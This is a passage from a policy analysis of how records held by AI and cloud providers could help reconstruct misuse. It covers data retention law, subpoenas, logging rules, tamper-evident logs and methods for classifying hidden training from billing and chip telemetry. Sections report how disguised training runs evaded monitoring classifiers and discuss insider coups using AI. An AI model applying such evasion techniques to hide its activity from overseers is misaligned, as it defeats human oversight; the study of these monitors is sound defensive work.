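The Court accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim and that the records could help. But it held that keeping them was itself a serious interference with privacy, even if nobody looked at them, because together they could reveal people's habits, movements and relationships. The Directive covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with no link to any crime and those whose communications were confidential for professional reasons. It didn't require a court or other independent body to approve access, and it had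 weak rules for securing the data and for keeping each kind only as long as needed.

Later rulings show which records governments can still require. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the Court ruled out national laws that imposed the same kind of blanket retention to fight crime, but allowed retention targeted at particular people or places. *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) allowed temporary blanket retention when a country faces a serious threat to national security. It also let governments require companies to keep basic identity data and, for a limited time to fight serious crime, the IP addresses of all users. A 2015 German law set shorter retention periods (four weeks for location data and ten weeks for most other data), but the Court rejected it too in *SpaceNet* (2022).

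In a 2024 case about France's system for catching people who share copyrighted files, the Court relaxed its limits on retaining internet addresses. It allowed retention to fight ordinary crime if companies store the addresses separately from other data, so that nobody can easily combine the two into a picture of someone's private life.

These cases are about communications companies, so they don't directly settle what a government could require of compute providers. A duty limited to the few firms that train very large models would closely resemble targeted retention, while a duty to log every small customer's use of AI would be more like the 2006 Directive. Even then, courts would be more likely to uphold the parts covering identity and internet addresses.

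The European Commission has returned to the idea of an EU-wide data retention law. In June 2025 it published a plan for police access to data, and its public consultation on retention ran until September. It was considering whether to extend retention duties beyond traditional telephone companies to services such as messaging apps.

### Demands aimed at critics and at chats

Recent events in the United States show how officials can use basic account records against lawful users. *A List of ICE Subpoenas to Tech Companies* (Trujillo, 2026), by a staff member of the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, collects demands to tech companies from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and its parent, the Department of Homeland Security. The targets included people who had recorded immigration raids, students who had attended a pro-Palestinian protest, and a retired man in Philadelphia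 who had emailed criticism to a government prosecutor.

Most of these were administrative subpoenas, which an agency issues on its own. If the company refuses, the agency has to drop the demand or ask a court to enforce it. At least seven of the listed demands used a customs power. According to EFF, the department's inspector general had previously found that the department abused that power.

The outcome depended heavily on the company. Google gave ICE data about Amandla Thomas-Johnson, one of the students. PayPal and Venmo disclosed data about a racial justice organisation in Minnesota, and T-Mobile disclosed data about the journalist Georgia Fort and others on the date of the demand. In most of the other cases, the government withdrew its demand after a user went to court or the company objected, but in two of those cases a grand jury subpoena replaced the original demand.

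Meta's handling of an account that tracked immigration activity in Pennsylvania shows why it is important to tell users about government demands for their records. In September 2025, Meta told ICE that the agency lacked the legal authority for its demand, according to correspondence that EFF obtained. Even so, Meta told the account's owner that it would comply unless they went to court within ten days. The owner did so with help from the American Civil Liberties Union, and the government withdrew the demand in January 2026. If Meta had not notified the owner, its private objection might have been the only obstacle to the demand.

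IBTimes UK's *DHS Sends Subpoenas to Google, Meta, Reddit, and Discord to Identify Americans* relays a New York Times report that the department sent hundreds of these subpoenas in a year. But according to IBTimes UK, officials said they were investigating threats to immigration officers and interference with their work, and some of the demands may well have had that basis. EFF's list includes no court ruling that a subpoena was illegal, since the government tended to withdraw its subpoenas before a court could rule.

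It is hard to tell how common the problem is. Google received 28,622 subpoenas of all kinds in the first half of 2025, according to EFF's *Open Letter to Tech Companies* (2026), and Reddit said most of the DHS demands it received appeared routine. But EFF mainly learns of a case when somebody objects, so its list omits most cases in which a company quietly complied. None of the listed companies received its subpoena as a seller of computing power, but the agency asked for the kinds of records compute providers keep: names, internet addresses, session times and payment details.

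Investigators have also begun to demand records of AI conversations. Abdalla describes a case in which a suspect told an undercover officer about prompts he had given ChatGPT, and investigators obtained a warrant for OpenAI to identify the user who had entered them. She considers this request well targeted, and it helped solve a child abuse case. But investigators started with the words and looked for the person who wrote them, much as they use a geofence warrant to start with a place and look for the people who were there. A government could use the same method to find everyone who had asked a chatbot how to organise a protest or where to get an abortion.

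Private lawsuits can also force providers to keep users' records. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. The order covered chats that users had deleted, but not those of enterprise and education customers, or of business customers with zero data retention. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended in September, but it still had to keep some of the chats it had already saved. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

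Nobody suspected these users of anything. They had relied on a promise of deletion that a court could suspend over a dispute between other parties. The order also showed that OpenAI could keep such records on a huge scale when required, which makes it harder for companies to argue that preservation is technically impossible.

### What each safeguard would cost an investigation

The most common compromise is to keep metadata and leave out content. This would protect people's conversations, but it would often remove the best evidence of what a misuser intended. That evidence was missing in the AWS case described earlier. Metadata-only rules also don't address the ICE cases, where the agency sought metadata.

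Targeted preservation is much better for lawful users. A provider deletes records on its normal schedule until investigators identify an account, and then keeps whatever remains for that account. US law already allows this, and the Court of Justice has approved a similar approach in Europe. But investigators lose everything the provider deleted before anyone became suspicious. That may not matter if a victim notices an attack within days, but it could make it impossible to prove a case against a company or government department whose misuse comes to light a year later.

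Short retention has the same weakness, though a law can reduce it by setting different periods for different records. Bills and contracts reveal relatively little about most customers, and companies often keep them for years for tax reasons. Prompts are far more sensitive, and a provider could delete them after a few weeks. Investigators of an old case could then probably show who paid for the computing and how much they used, but not what they asked the model to do.

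Telling users about a demand gives them a chance to fight it, as it did in Pennsylvania. It also warns real suspects, who might destroy files on their own computers, move to another provider or alert their accomplices. They can't destroy the provider's copy once investigators have had it preserved. A court can delay the notice when there is a specific reason to expect harm, which hinders an investigation much less than requiring immediate notice in every case would. When an intruder has stolen someone's account, notice goes to the victim, who may be able to help.

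Requiring approval by a judge or another independent body would deal most directly with the subpoenas against critics. It would also slow the early stages of an investigation, when police may have an internet address but not enough evidence for a warrant. If the law required probable cause for every name, police would never identify some users. A lower standard, like the one for court orders under the Stored Communications Act, would prevent fewer identifications, and a preservation request would keep the records from being deleted while the judge decided. Each step would need approval. In *Chatrie*, a magistrate approved the warrant at the start, but the warrant let police choose whose data to examine more closely and whose names to obtain.

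Technical designs can enforce limits that officials might ignore. A provider could store identities separately from usage logs and join them only after a court approves, which would preserve nearly all the evidence if the system worked properly. Lu suggests chips that report how much computing a customer used, and where, without exposing the data. These reports could show that somebody had trained a very large model, but not much about what the model was for. She accepts the general problem that the less information regulators receive, the less useful the scheme may be.

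Google chose the most drastic design, moving Location History from its own servers to users' devices in July 2025. It says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. Since no court order can get records from Google that it doesn't have, the change protects hundreds of millions of people from searches like the one in Virginia. But police investigating the same robbery today would have to find their suspect some other way.

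## The case that records will be missing where misuse is gravest

Customers of AI and cloud companies can often put their own data out of investigators' reach, as Google did with Location History, through their choice of settings, contract or data centre. Sceptics of provider records expect the customers with the most to hide to do so. A ministry can write its own contract, classify the work and run it in its own data centre, while a small-time fraudster has to use whatever service will accept a stolen card. If the sceptics are right, compulsory records would mostly cover petty offenders and law-abiding customers, leaving little benefit to weigh against the risks to privacy.

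### Logs that are off or have expired

A lot of evidence goes missing without anyone trying to hide it. Cloud companies usually log administrative actions automatically, such as creating an account or starting a machine. They tend to leave more detailed logs off because these are large, cost money to store and may contain sensitive data. AWS customers have to turn on both the log of who read which stored file and the log of prompts and answers that was missing in the Nova Pro case. Google Cloud also leaves most of its data-access logs off by default.

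So the customer largely decides how much evidence there will be. This works tolerably well when the customer is the victim, because a company that fears intruders has a reason to pay for good logs, but badly when the customer is the suspect.

Logs also expire. AWS shows customers the last 90 days of administrative events, and anyone who wants a longer history has to store a copy. Google Cloud keeps administrative logs for 400 days but data-access logs for only 30 days by default. OpenAI has normally kept software developers' prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to detect abuse. If an agency misused a model on AWS in January and a whistleblower complained in June, the default history would have expired in April, and a preservation request couldn't recover it. Investigators would still have the bills and the contract.

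### Services that store no content

Under zero data retention, an AI provider processes a prompt, returns the answer and stores neither. Exceptions vary by provider and can include material that safety systems flag or that the law requires the provider to keep. Hospitals, banks and law firms have good reasons to want this arrangement, so choosing it isn't a sign of guilt. However, it also kept some of OpenAI's business customers outside the 2025 preservation order.

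The provider still needs metadata for billing. That metadata may be enough to prove that a government office used a model heavily on the night of an operation, but not to show whether the office was choosing targets or translating weather reports.

Confidential computing hides content from the company that owns the machine. Cloud companies have long encrypted data on disks and on the network, but a processor normally has to decrypt data in memory to work on it, and whoever controls the machine could read it there. With confidential computing, the processor encrypts that memory too, using a key that never leaves the hardware. Before sending any data, the customer can request a signed report from the chip identifying the software it has loaded, a step known as attestation, and check that it matches the software they expected. If a court orders the provider to hand over the content, the provider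 can produce it only in encrypted form.

The provider can still see the account, the type of machine, the hours it ran and how much data went in and out. Attestation may also create new evidence, since the signed report identifies the program that was running. But investigators can use the report only if someone kept it and they have a copy of the program to compare it with.

### Private machines and classified networks

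Someone who downloads an open model and runs it on their own computer has no provider keeping records. Police can seize the computer, and a large private installation also leaves purchase orders, electricity bills and staff who remember building it. This evidence helps little if the owner has wiped the machine or if nobody suspects the owner. A company or government that owns its data centre presents the same problem on a larger scale, because the organisation under suspicion holds all the logs.

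Misuse is even harder to document in classified systems, because an outside company can supply the AI and know almost nothing about its use. The best evidence comes from a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon rejected those limits and designated the company a supply chain risk, partly on the theory that Anthropic could interfere with military systems. Anthropic responded by explaining how little access it had. AI News' *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026) quotes an Anthropic executive, Ramasamy, who told a court that the company's staff cannot log into a military system to change or disable a model, and cannot see the prompts or other data that military users enter. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company later said in its appeal filing that it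 has no visibility into its technology once the Pentagon deploys it.

Anthropic had an interest in saying this because its defence depended on it, but the government eventually stopped disputing the point. The same facts that showed Anthropic could not sabotage a military operation also mean that it could not check whether the military was respecting its terms. A company that can't see any prompts will find it hard to enforce a ban on mass surveillance.

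The compute provider may know somewhat more. Ramasamy said Anthropic could update the models only with approval from the government and its cloud provider, which AI News identifies as Amazon Web Services. A cloud company running machines for the Pentagon presumably measures their use to bill for it. But the staff who can see those measurements probably need security clearances, and could go to prison for disclosing classified details.

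### Insiders at AI companies

The leaders of an AI company may have even more control over the evidence than a government customer. They can use models before release, sometimes without the usual safeguards, on machines their company owns or rents. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers how a small group could seize power using AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, regards insiders as the most significant security threat, especially senior executives who have or can demand unusual permissions.

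It recommends that companies log their internal use of AI for later review as well as monitoring it live, partly because much of the preparation for a coup would look like lawful work. Lobbying is legal, and looking for a security flaw is the first step in fixing it. A pattern might become visible only over many sessions, and a reviewer could find it only if the company had kept logs of them all.

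Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes. This is a serious problem for internal logs, because an executive who can demand access to an unrestricted model can probably also demand that the logging stop. The coup scenarios are speculative, but the weakness applies equally to an executive who uses an internal model to spy on a competitor.

### When officials' prompts count as federal records

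Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* applies the argument to governments. It argues that they will use the most powerful AI in areas where only they may act, such as war, intelligence and law enforcement. Much of that work is secret, and legislators often lack the access or expertise to check it. Civil servants and soldiers have sometimes refused unlawful orders, as several South Korean commanders did during the 2024 constitutional crisis, but AI systems that replace them might obey. Forethought doubts that AI companies can provide the missing checks, because their government contracts "often require zero data retention".

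It makes that claim in passing, as an example, and doesn't name any contracts, so it is hard to know how often this happens. The Anthropic filings support the broader point for military networks but don't show what terms civilian agencies have agreed to.

Zero data retention at the company would matter less if agencies kept good records themselves. US law requires them to document their decisions and essential transactions, but not to keep everything. Under the Federal Records Act, recorded information becomes a federal record only if an agency made or received it in connection with public business. The agency must also have preserved it, or it must be worth preserving, as evidence of what the government did or for the information in it.

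National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, which went to agencies on 21 August 2026, applies these tests to AI:

| Material | Likely a federal record if | Likely not a record if |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The agency saves it in its own system and staff circulate it or use it officially | An employee keeps it only for personal convenience |
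| Answer | The agency saves it in its own system and uses it for official business | Nobody acts on it |
| Audit trail of AI use | The agency captures it and uses it, for example in an investigation | It stays in the AI system and nobody uses it |
| Meeting summary | Staff circulate it or treat it as the official account | It only helps one person remember the meeting |

The rule for audit trails is the most awkward for anyone investigating an agency. In one of the National Archives' examples, an agency keeps a trail of everything its employees do with an AI platform. When its security department suspects an employee, captures that person's trail and uses it in an inquiry, the trail becomes a federal record. If the agency's leaders are misusing the system, they are unlikely to open the inquiry that would protect the trail as a federal record.

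The provider's copy doesn't fill the gap either. The National Archives says that material sitting passively on a platform such as ChatGPT or Claude is not necessarily something an agency has "received". It counts as received if the agency downloads it or otherwise captures it for official use. Until then, the provider's normal deletion schedule, or its promise to store nothing, may not conflict with the records law.

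Even material that counts as a record may not be kept for long. An agency can destroy a "transitory" record, one it needs for less than 180 days and not for legal or financial reasons, as soon as it has finished using it. It can destroy an "intermediary" record once it has produced the document the record was for. A prompt that produced a first draft could well be intermediary, in which case the agency could destroy it and keep only the final report.

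This is sensible for most office work. Requests to a chatbot to shorten an email don't need to be kept permanently, and FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* reports that the government had more than 3.4 million AI users in May 2026. But the rules depend on the agency's own judgement about which uses were important. In *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, published by Just Security in September, Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) conclude that present law covers prompts only in limited situations. They warn that agencies effectively shield their decisions from oversight when they fail to create records of their dealings with AI.

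Some agencies may set themselves stricter record-keeping rules. The U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management* (2025) tells the owners of AI systems to capture the records those systems generate, including prompts. This policy shows that an organisation with many secrets can still log its use of AI, but the Army wrote the policy and can change it.

Forethought would go further than either the National Archives or the Army. It wants the law to require comprehensive logging of government AI use and to designate the logs as federal records. Agencies could then delete the logs only under a schedule that the National Archives had approved, even if no one had circulated a prompt or relied on an answer. The proposal does not specify how long agencies would have to keep the logs. If agencies could treat them as transitory, the logs would be little better than none. The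 logs would also contain much information about members of the public whose cases officials had discussed with a chatbot, so they would need the same protections against misuse as a provider's files.

### Why an outside company's copy matters

An agency that controls its own records can keep information from investigators by not creating a record, deleting it early or refusing to release it.

In recent disputes, each of these decisions has gone against disclosure. Truthout's *Open Records Advocates Alarmed as DHS Abandons Text Archiving Software* reports that the Department of Homeland Security dropped its software for archiving text messages, and that critics thought officials could easily manipulate the replacement. The White House dispute was over whether the Presidential Records Act applied at all. Historians and a watchdog group sued after a Justice Department opinion called the Act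 unconstitutional. DRG News (2026) reported that on 20 May a federal court ordered the White House Office, the National Security Council and others to comply with the Act in full. The court also barred them from using disappearing messages for presidential business unless they copied an official account. The case was before an appeals court by late August, according to American Oversight's *Trump administration endangering national security with records law stance* (2026).

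The group Democracy Forward asked the Department of Housing and Urban Development how a team there had used AI to identify regulations to change or remove. The Freedom of the Press Foundation says that the department withheld more than 100 documents, claiming that AI prompts were covered by a privilege meant to protect officials' internal deliberations. The records evidently existed, so better logging would not have helped Democracy Forward obtain them.

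Records at an outside company avoid some of these problems. The agency can't quietly edit an invoice on the company's server, and the company created the invoice for reasons unrelated to any suspected misuse. Courts, Congress and an agency's own inspector general can all subpoena the company. Microsoft's 2025 review of the Israeli military's use of Azure relied on records the company held. Many officials use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude under government-wide deals, so outside companies probably hold at least account and billing records for a large share of civilian use.

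When the government is the customer, however, classification and confidentiality clauses can silence the company just as a gag order would. Federal prosecutors could demand the records, but they work for the same executive branch as the agency under suspicion. A congressional committee is more independent, but it would need to know there is something to ask for.

A company may stay quiet for financial reasons even when the law allows it to speak. The Pentagon cancelled a $200 million contract with Anthropic after the two disagreed, and OpenAI then made its own deal to supply the military, according to WJXT's *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026). Anthropic won a parallel case in California, but Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a second court sided with the Pentagon in September.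 CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a computer industry trade association, criticises that ruling for widening the range of conduct that can make a company a supply chain risk and for leaving contractors less certain of their position.

Anthropic got into this dispute by insisting on limits to how the military could use its model, not by revealing what the military had done. Still, an executive who finds something troubling in a government customer's bills will know what happened to Anthropic and that a competitor took the work. Forethought's proposal to let national security whistleblowers speak to Congress would help, since an employee might come forward when the company would not.

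### How far the gaps reach

The sceptics are right that a well-resourced customer can avoid leaving prompts and outputs with a provider, but other evidence usually remains. Zero data retention and confidential computing still leave bills and account records, and even a classified data centre has suppliers. To hide all of this, a customer must control the chips, the building, the network and the people who run them. Few organisations can do that, but those that can include the governments people have most reason to worry about.

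Capable misusers also don't always choose the most secretive option. Anthropic's 2026 misuse report includes state propaganda institutions and an espionage operation against Ukrainian and other European targets. The institutions and the espionage operation used a commercial model, even though a state could have run an open one on its own machines. Hosted services are convenient and often offer better models than anyone can download. Anthropic can only report the operations it noticed, so this evidence is biased, but it does show that some serious state misuse passes through companies that keep records.

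Some gaps are hard to close, since no law can make a provider read memory that a chip has encrypted. Others exist because nobody has required better records. A law or a regulator could change default settings, lengthen retention periods or require the customer to keep its own log when the provider keeps none. For government programmes, officials could also be required to renew their approval periodically, which would at least create a dated record of who had allowed the work to continue.

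### The Justice Department's guidance for prosecutors

On 3 December 2026, US Attorney General Todd Blanche gave federal prosecutors guidance on judging how well companies control their use of AI, which the administration now calls "Super Intelligence". The guidance applies to companies that develop, deploy or use AI, according to the Department of Justice (2026). Prosecutors already consider a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to charge it, and the guidance adds to their existing instructions for assessing these programmes.

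Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI*, reports that Blanche's memo says prosecutors should examine whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what its AI system did and of the part people played, including their instructions, their decisions and any warnings. If a company chose zero data retention, for example, prosecutors should ask whether that was reasonable given the risks of the particular use, and whether the company kept other evidence. The suggested questions include whether independent staff could reconstruct an AI agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company could preserve evidence once an investigation began.

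This comes close to defining what a reconstruction needs, but it doesn't require companies to keep records. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the memo's cover page, which disclaims any new legal obligation or required "recordkeeping procedure". A company can still choose zero data retention. If its AI agent later places fraudulent orders and nobody can tell who instructed it, the company will have to explain that choice to prosecutors deciding whether to charge it.

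The incentive is probably strongest for large companies with lawyers who read such guidance, and weakest for a firm set up to commit fraud. Robinson also says it is unclear how prosecutors will treat companies that deleted data to comply with privacy laws. The department's task force may revise the guidance, so the answer could change.

Two limits matter more for the sceptical case. The guidance is about companies, so it puts no pressure on a government agency that chose zero data retention for itself. It also encourages the customer to keep the evidence that the AI provider doesn't. That is much better than having no record, but it leaves the evidence with the company under investigation rather than with one that has little stake in the matter.

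### The EU's log requirements

The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring "high-risk" AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their working life. This category includes many systems for hiring, assessing creditworthiness, policing and border control. The system's supplier and the organisation using it must each keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period.

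The Act is most specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Their logs must include the start and end times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. An investigator could use these logs to work out which officer had searched for a protester's face, and when. For other high-risk systems, the Act describes the purposes of the logs more than their contents, and it doesn't expressly require them to include every prompt and answer.

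These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery and medical devices. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An intelligence agency using AI for national security won't have to keep the logs that a police force will have to keep for similar high-risk systems. The six-month retention period for logs may also be too short. It would be long enough for a job applicant who quickly challenges a rejection, but could easily end before anyone discovers a secret programme. The EU's rules will therefore fill many gaps in ordinary commercial and police use, but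 change little in the gravest cases.

### Logs that reveal tampering

Both the American guidance and the European law leave important logs with the organisation that may later come under suspicion. A tamper-evident log makes this less dangerous. It relies on a hash, a short code calculated from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and with a good hashing method nobody can find different data that produces it.

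Each entry in the log includes the hash of the previous entry, so its own hash depends on the whole history up to that point. The organisation regularly sends the latest hash to an outsider, such as a court or an auditor, who keeps it.

Suppose an agency records how many requests an official's account sends to an AI model each day. Using a simplified hash, it multiplies the previous day's hash by 10, adds the day's number of requests and takes the remainder after dividing by 97. For the first day, it uses zero as the previous hash.

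| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in the original log | 12 | 85 | 20 |
| Original hash | 12 | 11 | 33 |
| Requests after someone alters day 2 | 12 | 15 | 20 |
| Recalculated hash | 12 | 38 | 12 |

On day 2, for instance, 10 × 12 + 85 is 205, which leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 97. At the end of day 3, the agency gives the outsider the number 33. Months later, someone changes the 85 to 15 to hide a busy day and recalculates every hash that follows. The altered log is consistent with itself, but its final hash is 12, not the 33 that the outsider holds. Deleting day 2 would give 43, which doesn't match either.

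With only the final hash, the outsider can tell that somebody changed the log but not where. If the agency had sent a hash every day, the outsider would see that day 1 still matched and that the mismatch began on day 2. This example has only 97 possible hash values, but real systems have so many that a forger can't find an altered log with the same hash. The outsider doesn't need to see the log, and a proper design makes it impractical to work out the entries from the hash, so a classified programme could lodge its hashes with a court without revealing what it was doing.

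The same idea can protect AI models. Forethought suggests hashing a model's weights right after training and storing the hash in several safe places, so that people can check later whether anyone has tampered with the model.

Tamper-evident logs can't recover lost records. If the agency destroys the whole log, the number 33 proves that a log existed but not what it contained. The logs also protect only what someone recorded. If logging was off on day 2, the official's 85 requests never entered the log. The log then contains only 12 and 20, the agency sends the outsider 43, and every later check succeeds. Later checks also succeed if someone enters a false figure at the time. Requiring an entry every day, even an empty one, would reveal that day 2 was missing, but not what the official did that day.

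An independent record could show that requests are missing. If the AI provider billed the agency for 117 requests from that account over the three days and the agency's log contains 32, investigators know that 85 are missing, but they still don't know what the official asked.

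## What usage and billing records can reveal about an AI workload

A provider can count a customer's requests without reading them, and it can learn more when the customer rents whole machines. Heim and colleagues argue that providers already have the information to estimate how much computing a large job used (compute accounting) and to tell whether the customer was training a model or answering queries with one (workload classification). Neither task requires access to the customer's code, data, prompts or answers.

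### Estimating the amount of computing

The estimate multiplies four numbers:

operations = chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds

The bill lists the number and type of chips and the rental time, and the manufacturer publishes the peak speed of each type. The share of that peak the chips reached is harder to find. They spend part of their time waiting for data, so an investigator has to assume a typical figure or use the provider's own measurements.

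Suppose a customer rents 1,000 chips for 30 days. Each can do up to 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and on average they achieve 40% of that. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, so:

1,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

That is about a hundredth of the 10<sup>26</sup> operations that triggered a report under the revoked 2023 US order. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) calculated that training with 10<sup>26</sup> operations would cost at least $350 million. At its assumed price of $5 per chip-hour, the 1,000 chips would cost $3.6 million.

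European thresholds are lower. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists training with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations as one test of whether a model is general-purpose. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If the customer had used the whole month to train one language model, that model would fall between the two thresholds.

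Most of the uncertainty comes from the share of their peak speed that the chips reached. If they averaged 20%, the total would be half as large. Without a measurement of that share, the bill can be used to calculate only an upper limit of about 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which assumes that every chip ran at peak speed all month. Peak speed also depends on the number format. Halving the number of bits typically doubles the speed, and providers don't usually track which format a customer used.

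Even with these errors, a rough figure is good enough unless the customer is close to a legal threshold, because the thresholds are a factor of ten or more apart. Developers can also estimate training compute from the size of the model and its training data. JRC, the European Commission's research service, compared the two methods across 23 estimates and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average.

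The total also covers everything the customer did with the chips, whether that was one large training run, 50 small ones or a month of answering queries, so it is only an upper limit for any single job. If someone uses several accounts, the total for one account will understate their use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends assuming that a single actor may be coordinating what look like separate cloud customers.

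### Telling training from answering queries

A model in training processes some examples (the forward step), works backwards through its calculations to find how each weight should change (the backward step), and then updates the weights. Answering a query needs only the forward step. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, put the backward step at about twice the computation of the forward step, so training takes roughly three times as much energy for the same amount of text. Chips training one model together also exchange a lot of data at the same moments, because they have to combine their results regularly.

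Heim and colleagues and Heim and Egan describe signs that a provider could look for:

| Signal | Large training run | Answering many users' queries |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Thousands or tens of thousands on one job | Possibly as many in total, but in small groups that work independently |
| Connections | Fast links across the whole cluster | Fast links within each group, and groups can be in different data centres |
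| Load over time | Fairly constant, with irregular interruptions from faults | Follows demand, often with a dip at night |
| Outside network traffic | Little | A constant flow to many different addresses |
| Power draw | Rises and falls together across the chips | Varies more from group to group |

The customer's order and bill cover the first two rows. In 2023 a customer who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider, so there are probably also emails about the cluster's size and layout. The other rows need measurements that many providers already take to keep their machines running properly. Providers can see less of what individual chips are doing when they rent out "bare metal" machines, on which the customer controls all the software.

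Some of these signs may become less reliable. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that when a model answers a question by reasoning at length or making many attempts, it sometimes uses as much computing as a small training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and answering may become harder to tell apart as the two converge. The number format is already a poor guide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that developers have trained large language models with low-precision numbers, which people sometimes assume are too imprecise for training.

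### Tests of workload classification

Heim and colleagues cite promising early results from classifiers that reached 95% accuracy at distinguishing AI jobs across ten model designs. The tests were fairly easy, though, because the researchers testing the classifiers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on only a few hardware set-ups.

Rahman and Tajdari set a harder task, using 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop chip to the B200 used in data centres. Training accounted for 867 runs, including 421 that they had disguised. Another 352 used finished models, mostly to generate text, and 185 were unrelated to AI, such as mining cryptocurrency or rendering video. Once a second, software read nine basic counters on each chip, including power draw, temperature and memory use. A classifier then used only these readings to determine whether the chip was training a model. It was right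 98.2% of the time and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training.

They then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to catch them. When they tested it on types of disguise it had not seen before, it was right 92.2% of the time on average. It did worst in the last round, when the disguises were designed with full knowledge of how the previous classifier worked. The retrained version caught between 43% and 87% of the unfamiliar disguises in that round. It caught at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several chips, which is reassuring because developers need many chips to train a very large model.

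Even a 3% false alarm rate could make it hard to monitor every customer. Suppose that 100 of a provider's 10,000 jobs are training runs. If the same rates applied to whole jobs, the classifier would flag 99 of the training runs and about 300 other jobs, so three out of four flags would be wrong. False alarms matter less in a reconstruction, where investigators already suspect a particular account and can check the result against its bill.

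The method also depends on readings that haven't been falsified. A customer who rents a virtual machine doesn't control the provider's software, but a company or government that owns its data centre could forge the figures or replay old ones. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests building the classification into the hardware, so that outsiders can be more confident about where a report came from.

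In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured a single Nvidia H200 from outside by clamping a probe around its power cables. They made 1,610 five-second recordings, 680 of them of disguised training. On the undisguised recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models that were not in its training data. A probe like this should also work when confidential computing hides the data, since the chip still draws power.

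Gargiulo and Kulp tested four ways of disguising training, each time using a classifier trained on only the other three. It detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, and between 48% and 88% under the fourth. An extra rule raised detection under the fourth to at least 98%, but they had designed the rule with that disguise in mind, so it may do worse against a new one. They used only one chip, and an auditor would need physical access to install the probe.

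Disguising the work cut training speed by 28% to 69%. If the 1,000-chip job slowed by as much, it would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours, and its cost would rise from $3.6 million to between $5 million and $12 million. The extra hours would appear on the bill, so a customer could hide the type of work more easily than its scale.

A reconstruction is possible only if someone saved the readings. An ordinary bill doesn't include them, and probe readings exist only if someone installed a probe. Nine readings a second from 1,000 chips come to about 23 billion numbers over 30 days, which would fit on a laptop. Storage is therefore not much of an obstacle, but the provider would have to start saving the readings before anyone suspected misuse.

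More detailed readings would also raise the privacy problem again. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that recovered the design and weights of AI models from physical signals. Other researchers reconstructed users' text from information about which parts of a model were active. A provider that collected enough technical data could hold something close to content.

### What the figures leave open

Even if a classifier could tell with certainty that a customer spent the month training a language model, usage records might not show what the model was for. A model that translates medical leaflets and one that writes fraudulent messages in the same languages could need the same chips, time and power, because the hardware does much the same arithmetic whatever the text is about. Heim and colleagues accept that providers can't currently check which data a customer used without seeing the customer's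 code or data. A provider can ask customers what they are doing, but Heim and Egan note that the answers can be hard to verify.

Important changes to a model can also be cheap. JRC describes how the research institute AllenAI further trained Tülu 405B, a version of an existing model, to produce answers that people prefer. This stage took about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, compared with 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> for the original model. On the H100s in the earlier example, it would take about 350 chip-hours and cost less than $2,000. The extra training improved the model's overall scores only slightly, but JRC warns that such methods can significantly improve specific abilities, including ones relevant to serious risks. Somebody who adapted an open model for fraud might therefore have a bill no larger than an ordinary small business's.

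Querying a model costs even less. As a rule of thumb, each token takes about two operations for every parameter (weight) in the model. The intruder who called Nova Pro in the AWS case used 1,070 tokens in total. If the model had 100 billion parameters, the request would have taken about 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations. One H100 running at 40% of its peak could do that in about half a second, for less than a tenth of a cent. A single answer could therefore help someone plan a serious crime at a cost too small to notice in billing records.

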